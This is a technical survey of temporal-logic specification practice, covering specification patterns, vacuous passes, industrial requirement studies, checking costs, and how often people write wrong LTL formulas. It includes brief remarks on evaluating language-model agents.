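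*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on agent harnesses, reports that commercial model checkers now include vacuity checks as standard. An agent harness is the software that runs a language model's actions and checks its work, usually with hand-written commands or test suites. The paper finds no equivalent of vacuity checks for these commands and tests. For example, a check that accepts an agent's code if no test fails will also accept it if no test runs.

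### Reporting more than a pass rate

Suppose an evaluation of G(r2 → F≤3 g2) consists of 1,000 runs, and agent 2 makes a request in only 50 of them. If 10 of these runs contain a late grant, the overall pass rate is 99%, but the pass rate among runs with a request is 80%. An evaluation should therefore report how many runs contained the trigger, how many of those passed, and how many were undecided. If 5 of the 40 runs without a late grant ended while a request was still open and within its deadline, the pass rate among runs with a request is between 70% and 80%, depending on how many of those 5 would have passed.

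The required sample size changes as well. If only 5% of runs contain a request, about 15 of 299 clean runs will contain one. Those 15 runs show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 18% of runs with a request end in a violation. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 6,000 runs in total, or tests designed to produce more requests.

A pure prohibition such as G ¬(g1 ∧ g2) has no trigger to count, and an arbiter that grants nothing passes every test of it. The evaluation should therefore report how often the forbidden event could have occurred, such as the number of steps at which both agents requested a grant, and whether the system did its job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) measures the second of these for language-model agents with the Safe Success Rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly while its actions also satisfy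 the formula. An agent that refuses every task satisfies any prohibition on its actions, but its Safe Success Rate is zero. A high rate can still include vacuous passes, because an agent may complete a task in which a rule's trigger never occurs.

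## How simple are the specifications people write?

The arbiter is a teaching example, and real systems could need far more complicated formulas than G(r2 → F g2). *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) is the best-known study of this question. It collected 555 specifications that people had written for verification tools and found that 511 (92%) matched one of eight patterns. A specification pattern is a template with blanks for the user's own propositions, such as "P is always followed by Q".

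Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett wanted to spare engineers from writing formulas by hand. In one of their examples, an elevator may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. Expressing this in LTL takes five nested "untils", and even an expert could easily get one of them wrong.

### Eight patterns and five scopes

| Pattern | Meaning | Example for the arbiter | Specifications |
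|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Q always follows P | every request leads to a grant | 245 |
| Universality | P holds throughout | the log is always on | 119 |
| Absence | P never holds | there is never a double grant | 85 |
| Precedence | P occurs only after Q | no grant comes before a request | 26 |
| Existence | P occurs at some point | agent 2 gets a grant at some point | 26 |
| Response chain | one sequence follows another | a request leads to a grant, then a release | 8 |
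| Precedence chain | one sequence comes before another | a grant needs a login, then a request | 1 |
| Bounded existence | P occurs a set number of times | agent 2 gets at most two grants | 1 |
| No match | | | 44 |

The first three patterns make up about 80% of the sample. In LTL, absence and universality differ only by a "not", since "there is never a double grant" and "there is always at most one grant" are the same formula. The elevator rule is an example of bounded existence, which appeared once among the 555 specifications.

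Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the run in which it has to hold. The scope can be the whole run (global), the part before some event, the part after it, or the stretch between two events. The fifth scope, "after–until", is like "between" but still applies if the second event never happens. Suppose agent 1 must not hold a grant during a backup, and let b be true when a backup begins and c when it is complete:

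- Between b and c: G((b ∧ F c) → (¬g1 U c))
- After b until c: G(b → (¬g1 W c))

If a backup crashes and never completes, the first formula allows grants from then on, while the second forbids them forever. With global scope, the same prohibition is just G ¬g1.

Of the 511 specifications that matched a pattern, 438 (86%) had global scope, which is 79% of the whole sample. The share varied a lot between patterns. Only 4 of the 245 response properties covered less than the whole run, compared with 44 of the 85 absence properties, so about half of the prohibitions applied only in certain circumstances.

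### Where the specifications came from

Dwyer and colleagues took specifications from published papers, asked researchers who had built or used verification tools, and posted requests to mailing lists and newsgroups. They also used specifications from student projects in two runs of Dwyer's graduate course. The systems included hardware protocols, avionics, databases and graphical user interfaces.

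This was not a random sample of requirements. The Property Specification Patterns project's web page, *Survey of Property Specifications*, says that the request went out in spring 1998 and asked for requirements that existing tools might be able to verify, so people were unlikely to send in requirements that no tool could handle. The 555 specifications also came from only about 35 sources, an average of about 16 each, and people who specify one system tend to reuse the same few forms.

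What counts as one specification isn't always clear, either. The web page gives the example that a lift must arrive with its doors open after somebody presses the button on a landing. This requirement is a single record, but it stands for a separate formula for each floor.

### What counted as a match

The authors classified every specification by hand. Most were direct copies of a template with the blanks filled in. They also accepted several looser kinds of match:

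- Equivalent formulas, such as ¬F p for G ¬p.
- Templates with a temporal formula in a blank. In 13 cases "P happens infinitely often" counted as universality, because it says that "P will happen again" is always true.
- Variants of a pattern. In 41 response properties, some other event must not occur between the trigger and the response, and in 8 the response has to come at the very next step. Both variants were new, and the authors added them to their system after finding them.
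- Specifications that were plainly wrong. In about ten cases the formula contradicted its English description or made no sense. If the intention was clear and fitted a pattern, it counted as a match.

The 92% therefore partly reflects a system that its authors adjusted to the data. Without the 49 new response variants, the figure would be 83%, still a large majority.

The second rule also affects the count of invariants. The survey contains 151 absence and universality properties with global scope. Subtracting the 13 "infinitely often" formulas leaves at most 138 invariants in the strict sense, a quarter of the sample. Response, a liveness property, was much more common, so the specifications in the survey are mostly simple but not mostly invariants.

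The patterns also describe only the temporal part of a specification. A specification counts as "universality" whether P is a single proposition or a combination of twenty.

The patterns fitted other people's specifications slightly better than those written by the authors, their students and their collaborators. Of the 251 specifications from outsiders, 6% matched no pattern, compared with 10% of the 304 from the authors' group. This is some evidence that the authors weren't just finding their own patterns in their own work. The outsiders' specifications were also simpler, with response, universality and absence making up 90% of them and 73% of the group's.

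### What changed when templates were available

The authors' circle wrote 165 of its specifications before the pattern system existed and 139 afterwards. The two groups look quite different:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global scope, among specifications that matched | 95% | 67% |
| Response | 57% | 37% |
| Absence | 2% | 22% |
| No match | 18% | 0% |

Chains appeared only in the second group. People seem to have written complicated requirements more often once they had templates for them, since a prohibition between two events is tricky to write from scratch but easy to copy from a catalogue. If this explanation is right, some of the simplicity in the rest of the sample comes from habit and the effort of writing formulas. The engineers may have left out conditions they needed, such as "during a backup".

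The comparison is weak evidence for this, however. Nobody assigned people to write with or without the templates, and the two groups of specifications may describe different systems. The people who had the templates had invented them or were learning from the inventors, so they had a reason to try the unusual ones. These problems also make the drop from 18% to 0% hard to interpret. The templates may have helped people express awkward requirements, or people may have dropped requirements that didn't fit.

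Dwyer and colleagues say it would take experiments with human subjects to find out whether patterns make specifications quicker to write or more often correct.

### Deadlines in car software

Response, the largest category in the 1999 survey, has no deadline. The eight patterns describe the order of events and don't include a number of seconds or steps. The closest the results come to a deadline is 8 specifications that required a response at the next step. The survey therefore doesn't show whether bounded response is common, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that "response" in general is.

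In 2005 Sascha Konrad and Betty Cheng added patterns with time limits and gave each pattern a fixed English sentence, such as "if P holds, then S holds after at most c time units". Post, Menzel and Podelski (2011), in *Applying Restricted English Grammar on Automotive Requirements*, tested these sentences on requirements from five projects at the car parts manufacturer Bosch, in areas such as engine control, driving assistance and car multimedia. The engineers had written these requirements in ordinary prose, without a verification tool in mind, so the study avoids one weakness of the 1999 survey.

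The sample started with 289 requirements. After removing headings, duplicates and statements that didn't specify behaviour, 245 were left. The results support the idea that a few patterns go a long way:

- Every project needed patterns with time limits, though the one in the earliest phase of development needed hardly any.
- Nobody needed bounded existence or any of the chain patterns, six patterns in all.
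- 39 requirements didn't fit. Of these, 25 said that something must be possible, for example that the driver must be able to start the engine when the gear is in "park".

LTL can't express this last kind of requirement. Post and colleagues added three patterns for it, which left 14 requirements without a pattern. Eight of those were too vague to formalise, such as one calling for a warning "in central line of vision". Five described what something should look like, and one concerned several control units when the project was building only one.

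To check the classification, two people independently formalised 30 of the requirements. Their agreement was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They disagreed on a requirement to use the voltage value from the car's data bus if the local measurement is not available. The person with little experience in the field formalised it as written. The requirements engineer added that an error must have just become active and that the bus must not be off, because he knew that the rule applied only then. Both used the same simple pattern, and the hard part was knowing which conditions to put in it.

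*Reassessing the Pattern-Based Approach for Formalizing Requirements in the Automotive Domain* (Filipovikj, Nyberg and Rodriguez-Navas, 2014) repeated the exercise with 100 unfiltered requirements from the truck manufacturer Scania. About 70% fitted a pattern, a lower share than before. Another 24% described data or settings instead of behaviour, and 6% could not be formalised.

Their examples also show how a list of templates can influence the counts. One requirement said that if a certain parameter is 0, the low-fuel warning "shall be set to Take No Action". They classified this as response, so the formal version only requires the warning to be set to that value *eventually*. The engineer probably meant immediately or very soon. Their list had no pattern for "if P holds, then S holds as well", but the Bosch researchers' list did, so a requirement like this would count as an invariant in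 the Bosch study and as a response property in theirs.

In another case, Filipovikj and colleagues found that two patterns fitted a requirement equally well. The requirement was that the system use a replacement value when the parking brake signal has the status "Error". This could mean that the system eventually uses the replacement value, or that it uses it from then on. The formulas for these two readings are not equivalent.

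A requirement that is simple on its own can still conflict with others. Post and Hoenicke (2012), in *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, examined 16 sets of requirements from Bosch, with 9 to 81 in each. Their grammar was even smaller, since they had left out the chain patterns. They looked for timing conflicts, in which a system can obey every requirement up to some point and then has no way to continue without breaking one. This pair is their illustration:

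- If the test signal is on, the infrared lamps are on after at most 10 seconds.
- If the test signal is on, the infrared lamps stay off for at least 6 seconds.

If the signal is on from second 4 to second 10, the first rule requires the lamps to be on by second 14, but the second rule keeps them off until second 16. A signal shorter than four seconds causes no conflict, so a reader who imagines a brief button press will not notice the problem. The tool ran out of memory on 2 of the 16 sets. It found timing conflicts in 7 of the other 14, although engineers had already reviewed the requirements.

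### Averages in banking software

The clearest difference between industry and research comes from banking. In *Specification patterns from research to industry*, Bianculli, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012) compared specifications for software that combines several online services, often from different providers. A later paper, *The Tale of SOLOIST* (Bianculli, Ghezzi and San Pietro, 2013), summarises the numbers. The research sample had 290 specifications from 104 case studies in published papers, while the industrial sample had 625 specifications for 100 services that one company had developed over ten years.

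Response and bounded response were the two most common patterns in the research papers, much as the earlier surveys would suggest, but they hardly appeared in the company's specifications. Instead, 81.9% of the company's specifications limited an average or a maximum over a period of time, such as the average number of requests per hour during business hours.

An arbiter can meet a limit on its average wait while violating bounded response, and vice versa. Suppose it handles 100 requests, grants 99 of them at once and makes the last one wait 100 steps. The average wait is one step, so the arbiter meets a requirement that the average stay below two steps, but it violates G(r2 → F≤10 g2). If every request instead waits exactly ten steps, the arbiter satisfies the formula, but its average wait is ten steps, far above the limit.

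A requirement on an average is also harder to express in temporal logic than bounded response. A monitor for bounded response needs one countdown, but a monitor for an average has to keep track of everything that happened in the period. Bianculli and colleagues designed a language, SOLOIST, with operators for counts, averages and maxima. Under certain assumptions a program can translate SOLOIST into LTL, so the difficulty is mainly that the LTL formulas are long and inconvenient to write.

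All 625 industrial specifications came from one company and describe services it offers to others. Such descriptions naturally promise an average response time. The code inside the services could have needed mutual exclusion and ordering rules that these documents omit. Even so, the study is a reason not to treat examples in research papers as typical of industry.

### Probabilities and robots

The evidence is thinner for probabilistic requirements. *Specification patterns for probabilistic quality properties* (Grunske, 2008) bases its catalogue of patterns on 152 properties from academic examples and only 48 real requirements from avionics, defence and car projects.

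A small count from the University of York gives figures for each kind of formula. The VERACITY project's *Types of PCTL-encoded Discrete-event Markov Chain Properties Analysed in 2016-2020 Research Papers* covers eight papers from leading software engineering venues and lists 17 properties:

| Kind of property | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability: the probability of ever reaching a certain state | 7 | 41% |
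| Reachability reward: the expected cost or gain before reaching it | 4 | 23% |
| Until, without a deadline | 3 | 18% |
| Other | 3 | 18% |

Reachability is the probabilistic version of F p, which is about as simple as a temporal formula can be. The table marks which kinds of property each paper used, so a paper with ten reachability formulas adds only one to the total of 17. It is more useful to count papers. Seven of the eight used reachability, and at most three used anything outside the first three categories. A nested formula like P≥1[G(r2 → P≥0.98[F≤3 g2])] would belong under "other". Eight papers are too few to say much about how often people need such formulas.

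Robot missions need more than "always" and "eventually". A catalogue for mobile robots has 22 patterns. Ten are about visiting or patrolling a list of places, often in a fixed order, six restrict where a robot may go or how often, and six are about reacting to events or waiting for them. Ordered visits resemble the chain patterns, which were very rare in the 1999 survey and never needed by the Bosch engineers. A catalogue is evidence that somebody finds a pattern useful, but it doesn't measure how often people use it.

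In *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2024) extended this catalogue to requirements about quantities such as time, energy and probability. They collected 51 such requirements from research papers published between 2014 and 2019. Some set limits that a run or a model can pass or fail, such as achieving the mission in 95% of attempts. In others, the goal is the best possible result, such as guiding people out of a building in the least time. These have no threshold, so they need a calculation like PRISM's best-case queries rather than a true-or-false verdict.

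Menghi and colleagues used the 51 requirements to create 22 new patterns, although they added some of these because they seemed likely to be useful. They tried the patterns on 21 requirements from papers published in 2020 and 2021. The patterns could express 20 of them, but their program could translate only 15 of those 20 into a version of PCTL with costs and rewards. So a model checker couldn't always use a requirement that fit a pattern. Because they looked only for requirements with quantities, their sample can't show what share of robot missions have such requirements.

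Of the systems surveyed, these robots are the closest to AI agents. None of the surveys counts the rules people write for language-model agents, and the differences between cars, banks and robots make it risky to guess the proportions. A ban on deleting files would be an absence property, and a rule to ask before spending money would be a precedence property. A daily spending limit would restrict a total over a period of time, which is closer to the bank's requirements than to anything in the 1999 patterns.

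## Why are most specifications simple?

People might write simple specifications because long formulas take too long to check, because their tools accept only simple ones, or because they seldom need more. Their requirements might also be more complicated than any single formula suggests, because they split them across many short formulas or move some of the complexity into the model. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

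### The cost of a longer formula

In 1985 Orna Lichtenstein and Pnueli published a method for checking LTL formulas whose running time is proportional to the size of the model but exponential in the length of the formula. Ignoring constant factors, the limit is

|M| · 2^|φ|

where |M| is the size of the model M and |φ| is the number of symbols in the formula φ. G(r2 → F g2) has five symbols, so the second factor is 2^5 = 32. For a formula with 20 symbols it is 2^20, or about a million. If the short formula took one second, the long one could take nine hours.

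Synthesis takes even more computation. In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave an algorithm that takes doubly exponential time, and Rosner later proved that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. For a specification of five symbols, 2^(2^5) is about 4.3 billion, and for 20 symbols, 2^(2^20) has more than 315,000 digits.

Most formulas are far from the worst case. In model checking, the exponential factor is an upper bound on the number of states in the formula's automaton. The automaton that searched for violations of G(r2 → F g2) needed only two states, although the bound was 32. Vardi makes a similar point in *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*, replying to critics who call synthesis impractical that it takes doubly exponential time only in the worst case. *Reactive Synthesis* traces that time to the step in the usual method that translates the formula into an automaton with exactly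 one move for each input. Bounded synthesis avoids this translation and instead looks for a controller up to a given size. This works well if a small controller exists, as it does for an arbiter that alternates its grants between two agents, which needs only two states.

For some logics, model-checking time doesn't rise steeply with the formula's length. *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, describes an algorithm for a branching-time logic, in which formulas can say "on all runs" or "on some run". Its running time is linear in both the model and the formula, so a formula four times as long takes about four times as long to check. If checking time kept formulas short, people who use such logics should write longer formulas than people who use LTL. The 1999 survey by Dwyer and colleagues includes both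 kinds of logic, but its published counts don't separate them.

Two other findings count against checking time as the main explanation. Most of the Bosch requirements fitted a few simple patterns, although nobody had written them for a model checker. And in the 1999 survey, people in the authors' own circle used more complicated forms once they had templates, which make formulas easier to write but don't reduce the time a computer needs to check them.

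### Languages restricted for speed

Cost has had a clear influence on the languages people use for synthesis. One of the best known is GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", which Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced in 2006. Its main part has this form:

(G F a1 ∧ … ∧ G F am) → (G F b1 ∧ … ∧ G F bn)

If the environment makes each condition a1 to am true infinitely often, the controller must do the same for each condition b1 to bn. The designer can add rules about the initial state and about single steps from one state to the next, but can't nest operators any further. With this restriction, synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states, although that number can still grow exponentially with the number of propositions.

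G(r2 → F g2) doesn't have this form, so the designer has to add a proposition, w, for "agent 2 has an unanswered request". w becomes true when agent 2 asks without getting a grant, and stays true until a grant comes. The requirement is then G F ¬w, since a request that never gets a grant would keep w true forever. The rule for updating w only relates one step to the next, so GR(1) allows it.

Extended bounded response LTL is another restricted language. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2021) argue in *Extended bounded response LTL* that it covers a large set of practical cases, and they report faster synthesis than with tools for full LTL. The argument for such a language relies on most requirements being simple. But its users have to write simple formulas, so their specifications aren't independent evidence that simple formulas are enough.

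Better algorithms can make some restrictions unnecessary. Geatti's *Temporal Logic Specifications* extends the same language beyond safety properties, using conditions like those of GR(1). His programs represent sets of states with formulas and often solved problems too large for programs that list states one by one.

### Tools that accept only simple formulas

UPPAAL, a popular model checker for real-time systems, accepts five forms of query. Four of them say that a condition holds always or eventually, on all runs or on some run. The fifth is the response property. The conditions in all five can only describe single states, though they can include clock readings. Apart from the response property, the language doesn't allow nested temporal operators, and it has no operators with deadlines.

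*A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time System Verification with UPPAAL* (Vogel, Carwehl and colleagues, 2022) compares UPPAAL's query language with a catalogue of 37 patterns, each with five scopes. Of the 185 combinations, UPPAAL can express four directly: absence, universality, existence and response, all with global scope and no deadline. These four are only about 2% of the catalogue, but they account for about 64% of the specifications in the 1999 survey, if we leave out the response variants with extra conditions.

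For other requirements, users have to add something to the model. Klaus Havelund and co-workers described three ways to do this, which Vogel and colleagues automated:

- A flag is a variable that records whether the system has ever reached a certain state.
- A debt is a flag that another event can clear. To forbid grants to agent 1 during a backup, the model sets "debt" to true when a backup begins and to false when it is complete. The formula G(b → (¬g1 W c)) then becomes the invariant G(g1 → ¬debt).
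- An observer is a separate automaton that receives signals from the model and can measure time.

One of their examples is a medical sensor network, which must detect an emergency within 250 milliseconds of a sensor reporting high risk. Like the monitors described earlier, the observer turns this deadline into an invariant. It starts a clock when it receives the report and moves to a state called "bad" if no emergency signal arrives in time, so the query only has to check that the observer is never in "bad".

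UPPAAL allows only one signal per transition, so the program of Vogel and colleagues connects an observer by inserting extra states before and after each state of interest. It also lets no time pass and blocks the rest of the model while the system is in an extra state, since these states could otherwise change the behaviour that the user wants to check.

For 25 of the 185 combinations, even an observer isn't enough. For example, if every grant to agent 2 must come between two and ten seconds after some request, the observer may have to remember the times of any number of requests, and UPPAAL can't store an unlimited number of values. If the designer knows the maximum number of requests in advance, several observers can run in parallel.

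Vogel and colleagues tested their program on three published models, two of them from industry, and reproduced the original results. The developers of all three had built observers by hand, so they needed to check requirements that the query language couldn't express. A survey that counted only their queries would have missed those requirements. Tool restrictions can't explain the simple specifications in every other survey, though, because many tools accept nested LTL formulas and the Bosch engineers weren't writing for a tool.

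### The elevator rule with a counter

The elevator requirement from the 1999 survey, which allows at most two arrivals between a call and the opening of the doors, shows how much a change to the model can shorten a formula. Let "at" mean that the elevator is at the floor. We can abbreviate ¬at ∧ ¬open as "away" and at ∧ ¬open as "here". The formula is then

G((call ∧ F open) → (away U (open ∨ (here U (open ∨ (away U (open ∨ (here U (open ∨ (¬at U open))))))))))

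The five untils describe five stages: the elevator is away, at the floor, away, at the floor again, and away again. The doors may open during any stage, and the elevator can skip a stage. If the elevator comes back a third time while the doors are still closed, and the doors open later, the formula is false because no stage is left.

The alternative is to add a counter, n, to the model:

- When somebody calls the elevator and no earlier call is open, n starts at 1 if the elevator is already at the floor, and at 0 otherwise.
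- Each later arrival with closed doors adds 1.
- After the doors open, n goes back to 0.

The requirement is now an invariant, G(open → n ≤ 2). Here is a run that violates it:

| Step | State | n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {call} | 0 |
| 1 | {at} | 1 |
| 2 | {} | 1 |
| 3 | {at} | 2 |
| 4 | {} | 2 |
| 5 | {at} | 3 |
| 6 | {at, open} | 3, violation |

The two versions agree on every trace. To allow three arrivals instead of two, we would add two more untils to the first version, but only change a 2 to a 3 in the second. The simpler invariant G(n ≤ 2) is stricter, because it fails at step 5 even if the doors never open.

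Writing out the counter also shows a choice that is hard to see in the nested untils. If the elevator is already at the floor when somebody calls it, the formula counts this as the first arrival. The elevator may then return only once with its doors closed, while the English sentence seems to allow two returns. We can correct this in the counter version by always starting n at 0, but the nested formula needs a sixth until.

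The example also shows that the worst-case bound can be far larger than the number of states a monitor actually needs. The nested formula has 40 symbols when written out in full, so the bound is 2^40 states, or about a trillion, while a monitor for the same requirement needs eight.

The invariant is short because the rules for updating n now express most of the requirement. If a programmer forgets to count some arrivals, the model checker may report that the invariant holds even though the elevator violates the requirement.

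### A long requirement as a list

Writers can also keep formulas short by dividing a requirement into parts. A system satisfies φ1 ∧ φ2 exactly when it satisfies both formulas, so a model checker can check them one at a time. For four formulas with five symbols each, the exponential factors add up to 4 · 2^5 = 128. Joining them with three "and" signs gives one formula with 23 symbols and a factor of 2^23, or about 8.4 million.

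This doesn't work for every requirement. The rule that the same one of two servers must stay online throughout a run has the form G s1 ∨ G s2, and a system can satisfy it without guaranteeing either G s1 or G s2. This also doesn't work in general for synthesis, because formulas that are realizable separately may be unrealizable together.

Reading a list one item at a time can be misleading. An item may allow a useless arbiter that only another item rules out, and two items may conflict, as the timing rules at Bosch did. An assumption may also be on a different line from the promise that depends on it, so someone who reads only G(r2 → F g2) won't know that it depends on agent 1 always releasing the database.

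Test results have the same problem. Suppose a specification has ten formulas and each fails in 1% of runs. If they all fail in the same runs, 99% of runs satisfy the whole specification. If no two fail in the same run, only 90% do. The ten separate pass rates are the same in both cases, so an evaluation should also report how many runs satisfied every formula.

Specifications usually come in lists, but the surveys don't record how the lists came about. An engineer may have divided one long requirement or thought of each short rule separately. The lists may also be missing some requirements. Dwyer and colleagues note that analysts are usually left to choose which requirements to check, and that their patterns are meant for particular aspects of a system's requirements, not for a complete description.

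### Whether engineers need more

The remaining explanation is that simple formulas are enough for most purposes. Zohar Manna and Pnueli held a version of this view for years. Their *Verification of Concurrent Programs* (1981) sorted the interesting properties of such programs into invariance, eventuality and precedence. *Proving Precedence Properties* (1983) gave a proof principle for each of three similar classes. *Tools and rules for the practicing verifier* (1990) presented a "minimal proof theory" for invariance, response and precedence, which they considered the main important properties of programs that run continuously. For each class, a small set of rules is complete, meaning that it can prove any property of that class that a program has.

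As Dwyer and colleagues summarise the claim, the most important and common properties need very little of the general theory of temporal logic. They think their survey supports this. By their description, about 77% of the survey's specifications belong to one of the three classes. The precedence class is wider than the pattern of the same name because it also includes prohibitions that apply from one event until another.

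The survey counted only the properties people wrote down, so it is better evidence that these properties are common than that they are the important ones. The completeness result doesn't settle whether they are the important ones, because it covers only properties inside the three classes. Manna and Pnueli illustrated their rules with a mutual exclusion algorithm, for which invariance, response and precedence are the obvious properties to prove.

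The Bosch requirements are stronger evidence, because the engineers could write whatever they liked and still mostly needed only a few patterns. However, these patterns included deadlines, and some requirements could not be expressed in LTL. The bank's specifications are counterevidence, because they include averages and maxima. Whether simple temporal formulas are enough seems to depend a lot on the kind of system.

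### Simple formulas and simple requirements

The best-documented explanations, at least for real-time systems, are that tools restrict what people can specify and that people move complexity from the specification into the model. Developers of these systems built observers because they had no other way to state what they needed. There is also decent evidence that simple specifications meet the needs of car software. Computational difficulty has shaped the languages for synthesis, but it is conjecture that it also keeps formulas short when people only want to check a system. It is plausible but untested that people deliberately divide long requirements. They may also avoid long formulas because these are easy to misread. To separate the explanations, researchers could give the same requirements to people with different tools and compare the results, including any changes they make to the model.

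Such a comparison would need a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on how people write the formula. For safety properties, one candidate is the size of the smallest monitor that reads only the original propositions. Counting the "violated" state, the examples so far compare as follows:

| Requirement | Written as an invariant | Monitor states |
|---|---|---|
| The agents never both hold a grant | G ¬(g1 ∧ g2) | 2 |
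| Agent 2 gets no grant before its first request | G ¬v | 3 |
| Agent 2 gets a grant within two steps of each request | G ¬v | 4 |
| The elevator arrives at most twice before opening | G(open → n ≤ 2) | 8 |

All four would count as simple invariants in a survey of formulas. But only the first can be understood from the formula and the meanings of g1 and g2. To review any of the others, an engineer also has to read the rules that update v or n.

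## How often do people and language models write the wrong formula?

Even a short formula can be wrong. About ten of the 555 specifications in the 1999 survey (2%) were plainly wrong, but there may have been more errors, because a formula can look sensible and still not match what its author meant. To measure such errors, researchers ask people to write formulas for requirements that have a known correct formula. In these experiments, people with some training in LTL get between a fifth and a half of their formulas wrong.

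### Translating into LTL and out of it

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake in his short introduction to LTL, and neither he nor the audience noticed. The team first collected questions and typical wrong answers from 90 students on a logic course, then tested three more groups. The tasks included translating an English sentence about coloured lights into LTL and explaining a formula in English.

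| Group | Wrong formulas (English to LTL) | Wrong explanations (LTL to English) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who reasoned aloud | 47% | 24% |

The researchers wrote only two formulas each, so their 28% comes from 58 answers. In all three groups, writing was harder than reading.

When people wrote formulas, their most common errors involved G, usually because they left one out. These errors affected 12% to 18% of all formulas, depending on the group, and more than a third of the wrong ones. At least one person left out a G on every question.

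Another error came up when the light had to be on in exactly one state. For the arbiter, the same requirement is that agent 2 gets exactly one grant. Fifteen students and two researchers in formal methods wrote the equivalent of

F(g2 ∧ X G ¬g2)

The sequence {g2}, {g2}, {}, {}, … has two grants but still satisfies this formula, because no grant follows the second one. These people seem to have read F as "at the first step where g2 is true", but F means "at some step". A correct version is ¬g2 U (g2 ∧ X G ¬g2), which also excludes earlier grants.

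Participants took these written tests without a model checker, and most were students at one university. An engineer using a model checker would notice some of these mistakes when it reported a strange counterexample. However, Greenman and colleagues point out that the tool gives no warning if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

### Three mistakes on the arbiter

Each row below pairs an intended formula with a mistaken one and gives a trace that satisfies only one of them. The last state of each trace repeats forever.

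| Mistake | Intended | Written | Trace | Intended formula | Written formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outer G | G(r2 → F g2) | r2 → F g2 | {}, {r2}, {} | false | true |
| "And" for "implies" | G(r2 → F g2) | G(r2 ∧ F g2) | {r2}, {g2}, {} | true | false |
| F for "at the next step" | G(r2 → X g2) | G(r2 → F g2) | {r2}, {}, {g2}, {} | false | true |

Without the outer G, the formula covers only step 0, so it misses the unanswered request at step 1 of the first trace. If the arbiter's model always starts without requests, the formula passes vacuously, so a vacuity check would expose the mistake.

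With "and" in place of "implies", the formula requires agent 2 to request access at every step. In the second trace, service is ideal because agent 2 makes one request and receives a grant at the next step, but the written formula fails at step 1 because agent 2 is no longer requesting access. Greenman and colleagues counted 17 answers with a wrong connective or a wrong proposition.

Whoever wrote the third formula wanted a grant one step after each request, but F also allows the grant to come at any later step. Greenman and colleagues put this error in a category for misused or swapped operators, which covers F, G and U. They put 25 of the written formulas in this category. Most of these had an extra operator, and swaps were rare.

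The second mistake is the least dangerous of the three for checking a system, because it makes the formula too strict and correct runs soon violate it. The other two make the formula too weak, so a checker accepts runs it should reject and nobody has a reason to look at the formula again. The mistakes that survive in real specifications therefore probably make formulas too weak more often than too strict, though none of these experiments tested that.

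### Errors about the end of a trace

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, tested people on both kinds of trace. Two classes of students who had learned LTL got 21% and 25% of their formulas wrong. Twenty-four people reached through a research symposium on finite-trace logics got 34% wrong. A class of beginners got 66% wrong after reading a textbook chapter and 63% after a lecture, on harder questions. The groups answered different sets of questions, and those who took the test at the symposium had 15 minutes, so the figures don't show that students know LTL better than researchers do.

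Some of the errors come from the change between finite-trace and infinite-trace semantics. Six answers gave F G green as an LTL formula for "green is on in the final state". That formula is correct on finite traces, but an infinite trace has no final state, so the right answer was that LTL can't express the requirement.

Other people missed that a formula can require a trace to go on forever. Suppose the arbiter must alternate its grants:

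G(g1 → X g2) ∧ G(g2 → X g1)

This is reasonable on infinite traces. On a finite trace, each grant requires another at the next step, but the last step has no next step, so only traces without grants satisfy the formula. Seven answers about a similar formula for a blinking light missed this problem and gave a length of at least three states as the only requirement for the trace. The "weak next" operator, which is true at the last step, avoids the problem.

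### Judging what a specification guarantees

Someone who approves a specification has to translate it and also judge whether every run that satisfies it is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well 62 people, most without training in formal methods, could make this judgment. Each participant saw 30 positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

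On average, the participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the experiment were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The same habit would lead someone to approve G ¬(g1 ∧ g2) as a complete specification of the arbiter, because they would think of a good arbiter that satisfies it and overlook that an arbiter that never grants anything satisfies it too.

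Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The length and nesting of the formulas made no significant difference, though all the formulas were fairly small, with 17 to 49 symbols.

The task was new to everyone and harder than explaining a single formula, so the 45% is not an estimate of how often engineers approve bad specifications. But it does count against the common claim that humans can interpret temporal logic. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal specifications as interpretable by humans, and none had tested this on people other than the authors.

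### Patterns and structured English

A template for response already contains the outer G and the arrow, so a person who fills in its blanks can't make the first two mistakes in the table above. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) compared the patterns of Dwyer and colleagues with plain LTL and with a query language for streams of events. The 215 participants, all computer science students, had to formalise rules like those in laws and company policies. Overall, their answers were more often correct with patterns, although the more advanced students did about equally well with patterns and the query language.

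Czepa and colleagues graded form and meaning separately. One of their examples is the rule that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened. The formula F a1 ∧ F a2 is well-formed but has nothing to do with the rule. As a correct answer they give ¬a2 U a1, but like the arbiter's ¬g2 U r2, this formula is too strong, because it also requires activity 1 to happen at some point. The weak operator W would have been right. (About half of the 57 students in *Little Tricky Logic* confused the same two operators.)

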